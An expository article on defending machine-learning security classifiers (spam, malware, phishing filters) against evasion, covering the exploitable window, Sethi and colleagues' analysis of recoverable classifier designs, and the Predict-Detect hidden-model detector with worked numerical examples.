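# Training a classifier in advance to detect attacks and retrain quickly

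## The attack and retraining cycle, and how the exploitable window is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam or ordinary mail, harmful software (malware) or harmless software, and questions a chatbot may answer or should refuse. Engineers usually build one by training a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels on a large set of past examples. They then deploy it, or put it to use on new inputs. In security, some of those inputs come from attackers who want the classifier to fail, and sooner or later some of them find a method that works. The harm depends heavily on how long the method keeps working. Choices engineers make during training, before any attack, can affect how quickly they stop it later.

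A spammer can test a spam filter by sending variants of a message to his own mailbox and seeing which ones arrive. He has black-box access, meaning he sees only the filter's answers. With white-box access, he would also have its parameters. Malware writers do much the same, and *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. Once a variant gets through, the spammer sends it in bulk. This is an evasion attack, which changes the input but not the trained classifier. After a while users complain, staff collect and label the new messages, and engineers retrain the filter and deploy the update. The spammer then starts testing variants again.

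Spam filtering has roughly followed this cycle. According to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), spammers first misspelled telltale words and added innocent ones to their messages, then moved the text into attached images in 2005. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders trained new classifiers on low-level visual features. Retraining also exposes a classifier to poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts its training data. Biggio and Roli mention an early demonstration in which training on spam stuffed with ordinary words caused a filter to block legitimate mail.

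Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to attacks, so a filter trained in spring will have lost some accuracy by winter. Concept drift is any change over time in the data a classifier receives. Adversarial drift is the part that attackers cause by adapting to the deployed classifier.

### The four parts of the exploitable window

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, distinguish two quantities that a defender can try to change: δ_P, the effort or time an attacker needs to degrade the model, and δ_R, the time the defender takes to detect the damage and retrain. They compare the problem to guarding a precious artifact, where thicker vault walls raise δ_P and an alarm lowers δ_R. They observe that most research on the security of machine learning has focused on raising δ_P.

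δ_R corresponds to the exploitable window, the time (or number of inputs) from the start of a working attack until an updated classifier that stops it is in service. The window begins with the detection delay, before the defender notices anything. The remainder is recovery time, which consists of collecting and labelling examples, retraining, and checking and redeploying the result.

Detection can be slow because evasive inputs can look like normal data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who shape their transactions to resemble legitimate ones. A monitor that compares incoming data with a reference sample then detects nothing unusual, even though the model's decisions are no longer reliable. The true labels would reveal the problem, but in fraud detection they arrive late, and poisoned records can enter a retraining batch before then.

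Labelling is often the bottleneck after that. For malware, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) identifies the cost of labelling as the main obstacle to keeping detectors current, since an expert must take each program apart by hand or run it in an isolated environment and observe it. Teams therefore work within a labelling budget, the number of samples they can have checked, and try to pick the most informative ones. They can then retrain from scratch on all the data or fine-tune, which means continuing to train the existing model on the new labels. Before redeploying the classifier, they should also check its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags as attacks.

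It matters which part of the cycle a method speeds up. In this invented example, an attack on a mail filter works for 144 hours (six days), divided as follows.

| Part of the window | Hours | Whole window if this part took half as long |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 72 | 108 |
| Collecting and labelling examples | 48 | 120 |
| Retraining | 4 | 142 |
| Checking and redeployment | 20 | 134 |

Making training twenty times faster would shorten the window by less than 3%, but some hours of an attack do more harm than others. If the volume of spam doubled every day, ending the attack earlier by the four hours saved in training would prevent about 11% of the messages, and halving the detection delay would prevent about 66%. Detecting an attack sooner can also mean waiting longer for training data. A defender who notices an attack after ten messages has only ten examples to learn from, and must wait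 for more unless the retraining method works with very few.

### Preparing in advance for a later reaction

In what Biggio and Roli call a reactive cycle, the attacker studies the defence and crafts an attack, and the designer then studies the attack and builds a countermeasure. A proactive designer identifies likely threats, simulates the attacks on her own system, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats all this before deployment. The reactive defences they list are detecting attacks promptly, retraining the classifier frequently, and having experts verify its decisions. They say that reactive defences may work better than purely proactive ones in some applications, but cannot prevent an attack nobody has seen before.

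According to Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in 2014, proactive work mostly delays the attacker, who needs more time, skill and money at each step of the arms race. In the terms of Sethi and colleagues, this raises δ_P.

Preparing a classifier for faster detection and retraining fits neatly into neither proactive nor reactive defence. Engineers do the work before deployment, but the benefit appears only after an attack has succeeded. The Predict-Detect system, for example, includes a second, hidden model to detect attacks. The usual tests tend to miss this benefit. Biggio and colleagues note that research on concept drift examines whether a classifier can recover quickly after a change, whereas security evaluation aims to identify threats to counter before deployment. An evasion test therefore stops before detection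 and retraining begin, and a drift test usually has no adversary. Sethi and colleagues argue that design decisions can make these later steps easier, and they ask researchers to report recovery time alongside accuracy. The request is reasonable but harder to meet than it sounds, because recovery time depends on staff and procedures as well as on the model.

### Drift with an opponent behind it

Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem for malware in *Approaches to adversarial drift*. Baqazi, summarizing the paper in course slides of the same title, describes adversarial drift as including both changes designed to evade the classifier immediately and changes designed to make future evasion easier, so the term covers poisoning as well as evasion. Kantchelian and colleagues proposed a separate classifier for each family of malicious activity, which limits the disruption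 any one campaign can cause. They also wanted the system to be responsive, meaning that once the defender knows the right answer for a high-impact sample, the system gives that answer from then on. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, so they added lists of known bad and known good items to the learned model. A list entry takes effect without retraining, but it does not help against the next variant.

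Their experiments split a malware collection in mid-April, with 60,000 malicious samples in each period, and compared ways of testing a detector while keeping false positives under 1%. The results showed that tests must follow the order in which samples appeared. A random shuffle lets a detector train on programs from after the attack it is supposed to catch, so the test overestimates how well the detector handles new attacks.

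Most methods for handling drift assume that the change is not malicious. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* argues against this assumption, because an attacker wants the drift to do damage and evade drift detectors. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls attack detection a worst case for reactive methods because the drift is continuous, partly adversarial, and changes the attacks and the harmless background at the same time.

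Routine retraining also does not necessarily help against evasion. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports a three-year evaluation of malware detectors. Active learning, in which experts periodically label selected new samples for retraining, gave the best detection score over time, 49.8, but white-box attacks on the updated detectors still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples, which the trainer makes by altering inputs so that the model misclassifies them. It cut the attackers' success rate to 0.1%, but its detection score was only 29.5. A plain combination of the two methods let 19.4% of attacks through. The paper's own scheme, which keeps retraining on both new samples and new adversarial examples, had a detection score of 49.0 and let 0.6% of attacks through. A defender could therefore update every month and never close the exploitable window if the updates don't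 reflect what the attackers are doing. These figures measure how well the updated detectors performed, but not how many hours an update took.

### The cycle at Facebook

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) gives the clearest account of the cycle in a working service. It describes the software that protected Facebook from phishing (the theft of login details), fake accounts and spam. In March 2011 the software made 25 billion checks a day. The paper divides the cycle into four phases called Attack, Detect, Defense and Mutate. During Attack, nobody has noticed the attack yet, so this phase is the detection delay. During Detect, the defender knows about the attack and is still building a response, so this phase is the recovery time, despite its name. During Defense, the response works and the attacker has not realised it. During Mutate, the attacker is looking for a way around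 the response.

The defender wants the Attack and Detect phases to be short and the Defense and Mutate phases to be long. Facebook prolonged Defense by still showing a suspected phishing account its own messages while hiding them from the intended victims. It prolonged Mutate by relying on features that are harder for the attacker to change, such as network addresses rather than wording.

Stein and colleagues plot one phishing attack hour by hour. It began with a small set of accounts and grew as victims gave up their passwords and their accounts became part of it. The system detected the attack in hour 8, immediately applied a first response, and then improved that response. Because attacks can grow this way, they rank speed of detection and response above accuracy in many cases. In their example, an attack has reached 1,000 users and will reach 100,000 by the next day. They would rather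 respond at once and accept false positives of 2% than wait a day to halve that rate.

At Facebook, a new attack regularly called for new features, meaning new measurements for the classifier to use. At first, engineers had to write these into the service's code, review and test the code, and push it to thousands of machines. This slowed responses, and faster training would not have helped. Facebook then built a small programming language whose expressions the system checks automatically and loads without a restart. Some delay also came from the data, because simple counters updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds but features that required a pass over a whole day's activity could be a day old. The hour-8 figure comes from a single attack, so it cannot show how much these changes shortened the window.

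### A proof in favour of reacting

If attackers always come back, a defender who learns from each attack might do just as well as one who tries to forecast attacks. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves a version of this claim for a company's security budget. It models the company's systems as a graph in which each edge is a step an intruder can take, such as moving from a web server to a database. The defender divides a budget B among the edges, and money spent on an edge raises the attacker's cost of using it. In each round, the defender commits to a division, the attacker sees it and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which path the attacker took.

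The reactive defender starts out knowing none of the edges. After each attack she shifts budget towards the edges the attacker used, by a factor that shrinks as experience accumulates, so that she does not overreact to the latest incident. Barth and colleagues compare her with a proactive defender who knows the whole system but must keep one fixed division. Over T rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds his profit against the best fixed defence by at most

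B·√(ln E / 2T) + B·(ln E + m) / T

where E is the number of edges and m averages a measure of how easy each edge is to defend. With ten edges and m equal to 1, the gap is at most 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and about 1% after 10,000. The reactive defender can even come out ahead. If the attacker values only one of many identical-looking targets, a proactive defender who does not know which one must spread her budget thinly, while the reactive defender finds out by watching.

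The proof assumes that no single attack is ruinous, since the defender must survive to use what it learns. It also assumes that the defender can move its budget freely and observe past attacks, and that attack costs rise in proportion to defense spending, which rules out a patch that shuts the attacker out completely. For a classifier, the difficult condition is observing attacks. In the model, the defender learns of every attack as soon as it ends and readjusts before the next one, so the exploitable window is one attack long by construction. Sethi and colleagues cite the result as support for reactive security in industrial systems, but it supports reaction only where detection and retraining are already quick. Consistent with this limit, Barth and colleagues advise defenders to buy monitoring tools and build a testing lab that can release patches quickly.

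### Units of speed

Studies of classifiers rarely measure the whole window in clock time. They report speed in five main units, and converting between them requires information the studies often omit.

- Inputs: how many items pass through before the defender raises an alarm or finishes an update. At Facebook's 2011 peak of 650,000 checks a second, a million inputs took about a second and a half. A service that handles 1,000 a day would need almost three years.
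- Labels: how many items people must check. If each takes five seconds, as a spam message might, 200 labels cost about 17 minutes of work. At half an hour of expert analysis per program they cost 100 hours.
- Examples: how many instances of the new attack the update needs before it works. The count omits the time the defender spends finding them.
- Computing hours: the processing that retraining consumes. Eight processors may finish a 64-hour job in about eight hours, if the work divides evenly, and labelling and review come on top.
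- Calendar time: hours or days from the first successful attack to the working update. This unit covers every part of the window, including the wait for a person to approve the release, but it depends on the organisation as much as on the classifier.

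## How the choice of classifier decides whether later attacks can be detected

All of these units depend on the exploitable window eventually closing, and Sethi and colleagues argue that with some classifiers it may not. To get past a very strict classifier, an attacker must imitate legitimate data closely, so the defender may be unable to notice the attack or train a model that stops it. If Sethi and colleagues are right, a classifier that is easier to evade can be the better choice, provided attacks on it are easier to detect and recover from.

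### One feature or two

Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2. In a mail filter, X1 might record whether the sender is in the recipient's address book, and X2 whether the message carries a valid signature. Legitimate mail has both, written (1,1), and malicious mail has neither, written (0,0). Either feature alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the designer can use either one or both.

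If the rule requires both features, only (1,1) gets through. The attacker tries combinations until he finds it, and from then on his messages match legitimate mail on everything the filter measures. If the rule accepts mail with either feature, then (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) all get through, and an attacker who chooses among them at random picks (1,1) a third of the time. The rest of the time, the defender can recover by switching to a rule that checks X2 if the attacker chose (1,0), or X1 if he chose (0,1).

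A patient attacker can learn by probing the either-feature rule that both features matter. He finds that (1,0) and (0,1) pass while (0,0) fails, so he sends (1,1) to be safe. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* compares this with a rule that checks X1 alone. Under that rule, (1,0) and (1,1) both pass, so probing cannot reveal that X2 is related to legitimacy. The attacker has to guess the value of X2, and if he guesses wrong, the defender can still use it to distinguish his messages from legitimate ones.

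An attack at (1,1) is a data nullification attack, a term that Sethi and colleagues take from Kantchelian and colleagues. The attacker's inputs overlap with the legitimate training data on every feature the defender measures. As with the fraudsters' disguised transactions, a monitor that works without labels detects nothing unusual in these inputs, and the model's confidence in classifying them isn't low. A jump in volume might still reveal the attack.

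Retraining fails because any rule based only on X1 and X2 gives the same answer to a real message and an attack that both have the values (1,1), however many labelled examples the defender collects. The defender must let the attack in, block real mail, or devise new features and gather data for them. At Facebook, writing and deploying new features was one of the slow steps.

### Evasion probability and adversarial certainty

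Sethi and colleagues extend the example to N yes-or-no features. The legitimate sample is all ones, the malicious sample is all zeros, and the attacker submits random combinations, of which there are 16 when N is four. For each design they calculate the evasion probability, which is the share of combinations the classifier accepts. They also calculate adversarial certainty, which is the probability that an accepted combination is the legitimate sample.

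| Design | What it accepts | Evasion probability | Adversarial certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | Any input with a 1 in the chosen feature | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Tight boundary around legitimate data | Only the legitimate sample | 1/16 | 1 |
| Boundary around malicious data | Everything except the malicious sample | 15/16 | 1/15 |
| Majority vote of the features | Inputs with at least three ones | 5/16 | 1/5 |
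| Randomised model | Inputs with ones in a randomly chosen half of the features | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Sethi and colleagues give 1/2 and 1/8 for the majority vote, the same as for the one-feature rule. The 1/2 is exact only when N is odd. With four features, a strict majority accepts five of the 16 combinations, which gives the figures in the table.

The two numbers in every row multiply to 1/16 because exactly one combination in 16 is the legitimate sample and every design accepts it. A random probe therefore has the same 1/16 chance of nullifying the data whichever classifier the defender chooses. The extra attacks that a looser classifier accepts are ones she can recover from.

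The looser design helps only if attackers stop searching once an input evades the classifier. Against the one-feature rule, a random guesser succeeds after two tries on average, and seven times out of eight the defender can still distinguish his input from legitimate data. Against the tight boundary, he needs 16 tries on average and always ends up at the legitimate sample. With 26 features he would need about 67 million tries, so the tight boundary would probably stop random guessing, but real attackers search more efficiently.

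### The simulated attacker and the measure of success

The experiments simulate an attack called Anchor Points, described in *Security Theater* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018). The attacker has black-box access and knows which features the classifier uses, but not its type or its training data. He starts with a legitimate sample, such as an email from his own inbox, and submits random variations of it. The variations that the classifier accepts become his anchor points. He then creates each attack input by slightly altering two anchor points and choosing a random point between the altered versions.

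*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) explains that the attacker varies his inputs because a defender could blacklist a single repeated one. The attack is indiscriminate, so any input the classifier accepts counts as a success. A targeted attacker would start from a particular malicious input and try to change it as little as possible.

For the 2018 analysis, Sethi and colleagues added a more careful attacker. He trains 50 models of his own on the responses to his probes, each using a random half of the features, and keeps only the anchor points on which at least 45 of the models agree. This filtering runs on his own computer and needs no extra probes.

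To judge how recoverable an attack is, they define Adversarial Margin Density (AMD) as the share of attack inputs getting past the deployed classifier that are disputed by a separate set of models. The defender trains these 50 simple linear models on the original data, again giving each a random half of the features. An input is disputed if the shares of models voting "legitimate" and "malicious" differ by at most 0.5, meaning that 13 to 37 of the 50 vote "legitimate". The vote splits when an attacker imitates only some of the legitimate features, but nearly all the models vote "legitimate" when the attacker imitates every one.

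An attack with a high AMD should be easier to detect without labels and easier to train against, but Sethi and colleagues did not run a detector, retrain a classifier or time anything. AMD measures how distinguishable the attacks are, which is a precondition for a short window, but not how many hours detection or recovery would take. The formula also oddly counts inputs as undisputed when nearly all 50 models classify them as malicious, although these inputs would be the easiest to catch.

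The experiments used five datasets, with results averaged over 30 runs. One dataset consists of 500 artificial points with ten equally informative features. Another contains 1,886 records of mouse movements by people and bots, and a third describes 11,055 web pages, some of them phishing pages. The other two contain about 1,500 handwritten digits each. In one, 0 represents legitimate samples and 8 represents malicious ones, and in the other, 7 is legitimate and 1 is malicious.

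### Tight boundaries

A one-class classifier learns only from legitimate data and accepts only inputs close to it. Sethi and colleagues compared it with an ordinary two-class classifier on a two-feature version of the artificial data, the full ten-feature version and the mouse movements. They left out the other datasets because one-class models were not accurate enough on them. The last column below combines their figures to show how many of every 100 attack inputs were both accepted and undisputed.

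| Data | Classifier | Accepted per 100 attacks | AMD | Accepted and undisputed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | One-class | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Artificial, 2 features | Two-class | 89 | 0.85 | 13 |
| Artificial, 10 features | One-class | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Artificial, 10 features | Two-class | 99 | 0.28 | 71 |
| Mouse movements | One-class | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Mouse movements | Two-class | 99 | 0.14 | 85 |

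AMD was zero for the one-class classifier every time, as the argument predicts. The last column supports the argument less well. With ten features, the strict classifier let in four undisputed attacks and the looser one let in 71. The two did about equally well on the mouse movements, and the looser classifier was clearly better only on the two-feature data.

The argument can still hold, because a defender doesn't need to catch every attack input individually. If the 28 disputed inputs raise an alarm and lead to a successful update, that update also helps stop the 71 that looked normal. The four that got past the strict classifier might never raise an alarm. Which outcome is worse depends on how quickly the alarm and the update come, and the experiment didn't measure either.

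Work on images supports the idea that stricter classifiers force attackers to imitate more closely. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that adversarial examples made against ordinary classifiers looked like noisy versions of the original picture, while those made against classifiers hardened by adversarial training often looked to people like real members of another class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that about 90% of human raters' answers no longer named the original category when the changes to the images were ten times as large as those used to harden the model.

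These results also point to a weakness in the argument, because an input changed enough to pass as legitimate may no longer do harm. A picture of a cat that has changed so much that people see a dog can hardly be called an attack, and a spam message that reads exactly like a friendly letter sells nothing. Data nullification is a danger where an input can match every measured feature and still do harm, as when a fake login page copies a bank's real one but sends the password elsewhere. The Anchor Points attacker never has to preserve any harmful effect, so the experiments probably make close imitation look easier than it is for many real attackers.

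### Complex and randomised models

A common way to harden a classifier is to spread its decision over many features, so that changing a few has little effect. Sethi and colleagues compared an ensemble of 50 linear models, each using half of the features, with a single linear model that favours few features. The basic attacker's evasion rates against the two differed by only one percentage point on average, because resistance to small changes helps little against an attacker who can submit anything.

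The careful attacker also learned to avoid inputs on which the ensemble's models disagreed. His filtering reduced AMD from 0.62 to 0.19 on the phishing pages and from 0.19 to 0.002 on the mouse movements. Across the five datasets, AMD fell by 0.38 on average, while more than 99% of his inputs got through. This is the best evidence in the analysis that an attacker can learn all the available information from a classifier that uses it.

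The randomised design deliberately gives inconsistent answers. If 80% of the ensemble considers an input legitimate, the classifier accepts it 80% of the time. This reduced the basic attacker's success rate by 22.9% on average, but he regained most of the loss by submitting each probe five times and keeping only those that passed every time. An input that half the models consider legitimate passes all five times only 3% of the time, whereas one that 99% consider legitimate does so 95% of the time. Repeated probing therefore leads the attacker towards inputs on which the models agree. Sethi and colleagues don't report AMD for this design, only success rates, so its effect on later detection is an inference.

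*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that randomising a classifier can help attackers who try repeatedly. If a randomised classifier stops a given input 90% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time. In the paper's tests on small photographs, a well-known randomised defence did worse against repeated attempts than the same defence with its random noise fixed. Randomness did help somewhat in another defence, which cleans images before classifying them. Fixing the noise reduced that defence's accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, but alternating among three fixed noise patterns restored it.

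Researchers are still developing randomised ensembles. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) trains models on different subsets of features and uses a random few of them to answer each query. It evaluates the defence by how many queries an attacker needs to evade it. This measures the attacker's effort, δ_P, but not what the defender can do afterwards.

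### Hiding the importance of some features

Sethi and colleagues propose leaving some informative features out of the deployed classifier. The attacker may know that these features exist, but probing the classifier suggests they don't matter. In the experiment, they hid a random half of the features from the classifier during training, then ran the careful attacker against it. Nearly all of the attacker's inputs still evaded the classifier. The last column shows how many of them would also have fooled a model trained on the hidden half.

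| Data | Training accuracy, all features | Training accuracy, half hidden | AMD, all features | AMD, half hidden | Attacks that fool a model of the hidden half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.075 | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.65 | 32% |
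| Digits 7 and 1 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 32% |

AMD rose on every dataset, by 0.28 on average. The gain was large for phishing pages and digits, but on the mouse movements fewer than 8% of the successful attacks became disputed. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points on every dataset, which Sethi and colleagues describe as marginal, but the error rate rose from 6.9% to 10.6% on phishing pages and tenfold on the digits 7 and 1. The defender has these extra errors even when there is no attack.

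The design also needs enough independent, informative features for each half to work on its own. The artificial data has them by construction. If one feature carries most of the information, the defender must either expose it or deploy a poor classifier. If the features are correlated, an attacker who imitates the visible ones may get the hidden ones right without trying.

Attackers may also learn about the hidden features without probing the classifier. The approach relies on their not having the original training data, but spammers receive legitimate mail too. A spammer with a few hundred ordinary messages could train his own model and discover which features matter. Even the simulated attacker starts from a legitimate sample, which already has realistic values for the hidden features. That may be why two-thirds of his inputs would have fooled the hidden half on the artificial data, where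 guessing would succeed about half the time. Sethi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could stay closer to his starting sample on every feature that seemed irrelevant.

### Whether easier evasion is worth the price

Trading resistance for detection makes sense only if detection is the easier task. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) casts doubt on this by proving that a detector that reliably handles alterations up to a certain size could be turned into a classifier that withstands alterations half that size, though the classifier would be too slow for practical use. For 12 of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, which suggests that the claims were overstated.

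The proof applies to detectors that must judge each altered input correctly. A defender who watches a stream of mail has an easier job, since she only has to notice that disputed messages are becoming more common. But *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows how to construct data streams that change without triggering commonly used drift detectors.

The harm from attacks also depends on how often attackers succeed and how long each repair takes. Suppose attackers get past a strict filter once a year, and the defender needs 60 days to develop new features. They get past a looser filter every month, but each repair takes three days. The looser filter is then open to attack for 36 days a year, compared with 60 for the strict one. If each repair to the looser filter took six days, it would be open for 72 days. These numbers are invented, and the 2018 analysis has no real ones because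 its designers left secure retraining to future work.

Counting days also makes sense only if the defender can survive being attacked, and Barth and colleagues' proof in favour of reactive security requires the same condition. A mail provider can survive twelve short waves of spam, but a hospital that a single piece of malware could shut down would do better with the strict classifier, even if the eventual repair took months.

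## Predict-Detect: a second, hidden model that watches for attacks

A defender can train a second model on the hidden features and use it to detect attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic's *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) proposes this design under the name Predict-Detect. The prediction model answers users, and attackers can probe it as often as they like. The detection model classifies the same inputs from different features, and nobody outside the organisation sees its answers. An attacker can learn to fool the prediction model by probing it, but he learns nothing about the detection model this way. If his inputs fool only the prediction model, the two models start to disagree more often, and the defender can notice this before anyone has labelled any attacks.

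### Dividing the features

The defender first ranks the features by how well each separates legitimate from malicious training examples. Predict-Detect measures this with the F-value from analysis of variance, which is high when a feature's average differs a lot between the two classes compared with its spread within each class. The defender then assigns the ranked features alternately to the two models, so one gets the first, third, fifth and so on, and the other gets the rest. A random split might give most of the informative features to one model and leave the other too weak to be useful.

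In some systems, there is an obvious way to split the features between the two models. For example, a login system that checks both a face and a fingerprint could give one to each model. The designers suggest grouping correlated features before dividing them, but in their experiments they dealt the features out without grouping them first.

Both models receive the complete input. During training, the defender replaces the features a model should ignore with a constant value, so the model learns to give them no weight.

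The designers trained linear classifiers on five security datasets, first with all the features and then with each half, to estimate how much splitting the features reduces accuracy.

| Data | Features | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 26 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Phishing pages | 46 | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Spam | 499 | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| SpamAssassin mail | 499 | 97.5% | 96.7% |
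| Network intrusions | 122 | 98.1% | 97.1% |

The mail classifiers performed only slightly worse. Even when the designers divided the mail features into ten groups, a classifier trained on any one group scored within ten percentage points of the one trained on all the features. On phishing pages, however, the error rate more than doubled, from 3.7% to 7.9%.

### The disagreement score and the alarm

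For each input X_t, the system sets Dis(X_t) to 1 if the two models give different answers and to 0 if they agree. It then updates a running average:

PD_t = λ·PD_(t−1) + (1 − λ)·Dis(X_t), where λ = (N − 1)/N

N is the chunk size, which is 500 in the main experiments. Each new input then has a weight of 1/500, and its influence halves after about 346 more inputs.

Before deployment, the defender needs to know how often the models normally disagree. She divides the training data into ten parts, trains both models on nine of them, and measures disagreement on the tenth. Repeating this for each part gives an average, PD_ref, and a standard deviation, σ_ref. The system raises an alarm when

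|PD_t − PD_ref| > θ·σ_ref

where θ sets the sensitivity. The designers mostly use θ = 3.

After an alarm, the system collects the next N inputs, people label them, and the defender checks the prediction model's accuracy on them. If accuracy has fallen by more than θ times its standard deviation, she treats the attack as confirmed and retrains both models on the newly labelled inputs. Otherwise she counts a false alarm and discards the labels. The old prediction model keeps answering users during this process, so any attack keeps working.

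Suppose the models normally disagree on 2% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 1%, so the alarm threshold is 5%. An attack then raises disagreement to 45%. After t inputs, the expected running average is 0.45 − 0.43 × 0.998^t, which passes 0.05 at the 37th input. The system must then collect 500 more inputs. On a service that receives 1,000 inputs a day, the alarm comes within an hour and the collection takes another 12 hours. Labelling the 500 inputs takes about 42 minutes at five seconds each, or 250 hours at half an hour each. A method that needed fewer labels could shorten this delay much more than an instant alarm, which would save less than an hour.

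Doubling N to 1,000 would delay the alarm to about the 73rd input and double the number of inputs to collect. In return, the average would fluctuate less and cause fewer false alarms.

The example also assumes that about half the traffic is malicious. If the models disagree on 88% of attack inputs and 2% of others, the delay grows quickly as attacks become rarer. The figures below exclude chance fluctuations.

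| Malicious share of traffic | Disagreement during the attack | Inputs before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 37 |
| 10% | 10.6% | 215 |
| 5% | 6.3% | 598 |
| 1% | 2.9% | No alarm |

With these numbers, the average never reaches the threshold if attacks make up less than about 3.5% of traffic. Lowering θ to 1.5, as the designers did for streams with few attacks, would reduce that limit to about 1.7% but cause more false alarms. A large mail provider facing a small, targeted campaign might therefore get no warning.

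### How the designers simulated attacks

Recorded data cannot test this design properly, because an attacker's inputs depend on the classifier he is trying to fool. The designers wrote a simulator, AP-Stream, that attacks the deployed classifier with the Anchor Points method and arranges the results as a stream. They used the same datasets as the analysis of classifier designs, except for the digits 7 and 1.

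Each stream had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The first 1,000 contained only ordinary examples of both classes. The attacker then began probing, hiding his probes among the ordinary malicious inputs at a rate of 5%. At input 10,000 he switched to attacking. This was the careful version of the attacker, who here discarded any probe that his own models classified with less than 80% confidence. The designers averaged the results over ten runs.

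The evaluation compared Predict-Detect with three alternatives. The first was a classifier that never changes, which gives a lower bound on performance. The second was a system that immediately receives the correct label for every input and raises an alarm when errors increase, which gives a rough upper bound. The third was MD3, a detector that also works without labels.

### MD3 and the margin of uncertainty

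Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, developed MD3 to reduce the amount of labelling needed. They estimate that labelling 0.5% of the roughly 500 million daily tweets would cost $50,000 a day and require 350 people. Much of that work would only confirm that the classifier was still accurate.

MD3 (Margin Density Drift Detection) tracks the share of inputs that fall in a classifier's margin, the region where its answers are least certain, and raises an alarm if that share rises or falls sharply. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary and has a margin on either side of it. An input x lies in the margin if |w·x + b| ≤ 1, where w and b define the boundary. For an ensemble, the margin consists of the inputs on which its models' votes are closely divided.

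The method ignores many changes that do not affect the classifier's answers. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on six datasets by scrambling some features of one class halfway through the stream. Scrambling the most informative quarter of the features lowered accuracy, and MD3 detected the change every time. Scrambling the least informative quarter barely changed accuracy, and MD3 raised no alarm. A detector that compared the distributions of all features raised at least one false alarm on every dataset.

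MD3 also did well on recorded data in which phishing pages changed over time. Accuracy was 86.9% without updates and 92.9% with every page labelled. The two versions of MD3 reached 90.8% and 91.7% with labels for only 5.3% of the pages.

It works best when some informative features change and others stay the same, because the evidence then conflicts and inputs land in the margin. A careful attacker imitates all the features that affect the classifier's answers, so his inputs land well outside the margin.

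### Results for one attack

The table gives accuracy over the whole stream, including the 10,000 inputs before the attack. The last two columns differ in whether Predict-Detect ranks and splits the features again when it retrains or keeps the original split.

| Data | No response | Every input labelled | MD3 | Predict-Detect, reshuffled | Predict-Detect, split kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 95.7% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 85.4% |
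| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 93.8% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 91.8% |

MD3 missed the attack on all four datasets, while both versions of Predict-Detect detected it. With reshuffling, Predict-Detect used labels for 2.5% of the inputs (500 out of 20,000), which is one round of labelling. Keeping the split led to some false alarms and raised the share of labelled inputs to 5% on the artificial data and 4.2% on the phishing pages.

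The comparison with MD3 favors Predict-Detect, because the attack was well adapted to MD3 and no attack was adapted to Predict-Detect in the same way. In these experiments, MD3 monitored an ensemble of 50 linear models, each trained on half the features, and counted an input as uncertain when the ensemble's confidence was below 50%. The attacker filtered his probes with the same kind of ensemble and a stricter limit. The designers say this filtering is meant to represent attackers who evade detectors of this type.

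Accuracy over the whole stream is also a poor measure of how long the exploitable window lasts. If the phishing classifier was about 93% accurate before the attack, its average of 68.9% with no response to the attack implies that it was about 45% accurate during the attack. Every 500 extra inputs in the window would then lower the stream's average by only 1.2 percentage points. A window twice as long would be hard to notice in the table, especially because Predict-Detect also loses some accuracy by using only half the features to answer users. Predict-Detect's designers describe the detection lag as minimal and plot it, but they don't report how many inputs arrived between the start of the attack and the alarm.

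In the earlier experiments with hidden features, 47% of successful attacks on phishing pages also fooled a model trained on the hidden half. As a rough estimate, the two models would therefore disagree on about 27% of inputs in a stream that is half malicious. With the invented reference values used above, the alarm would come after about 63 inputs, still far fewer than the 500 to be collected for labeling.

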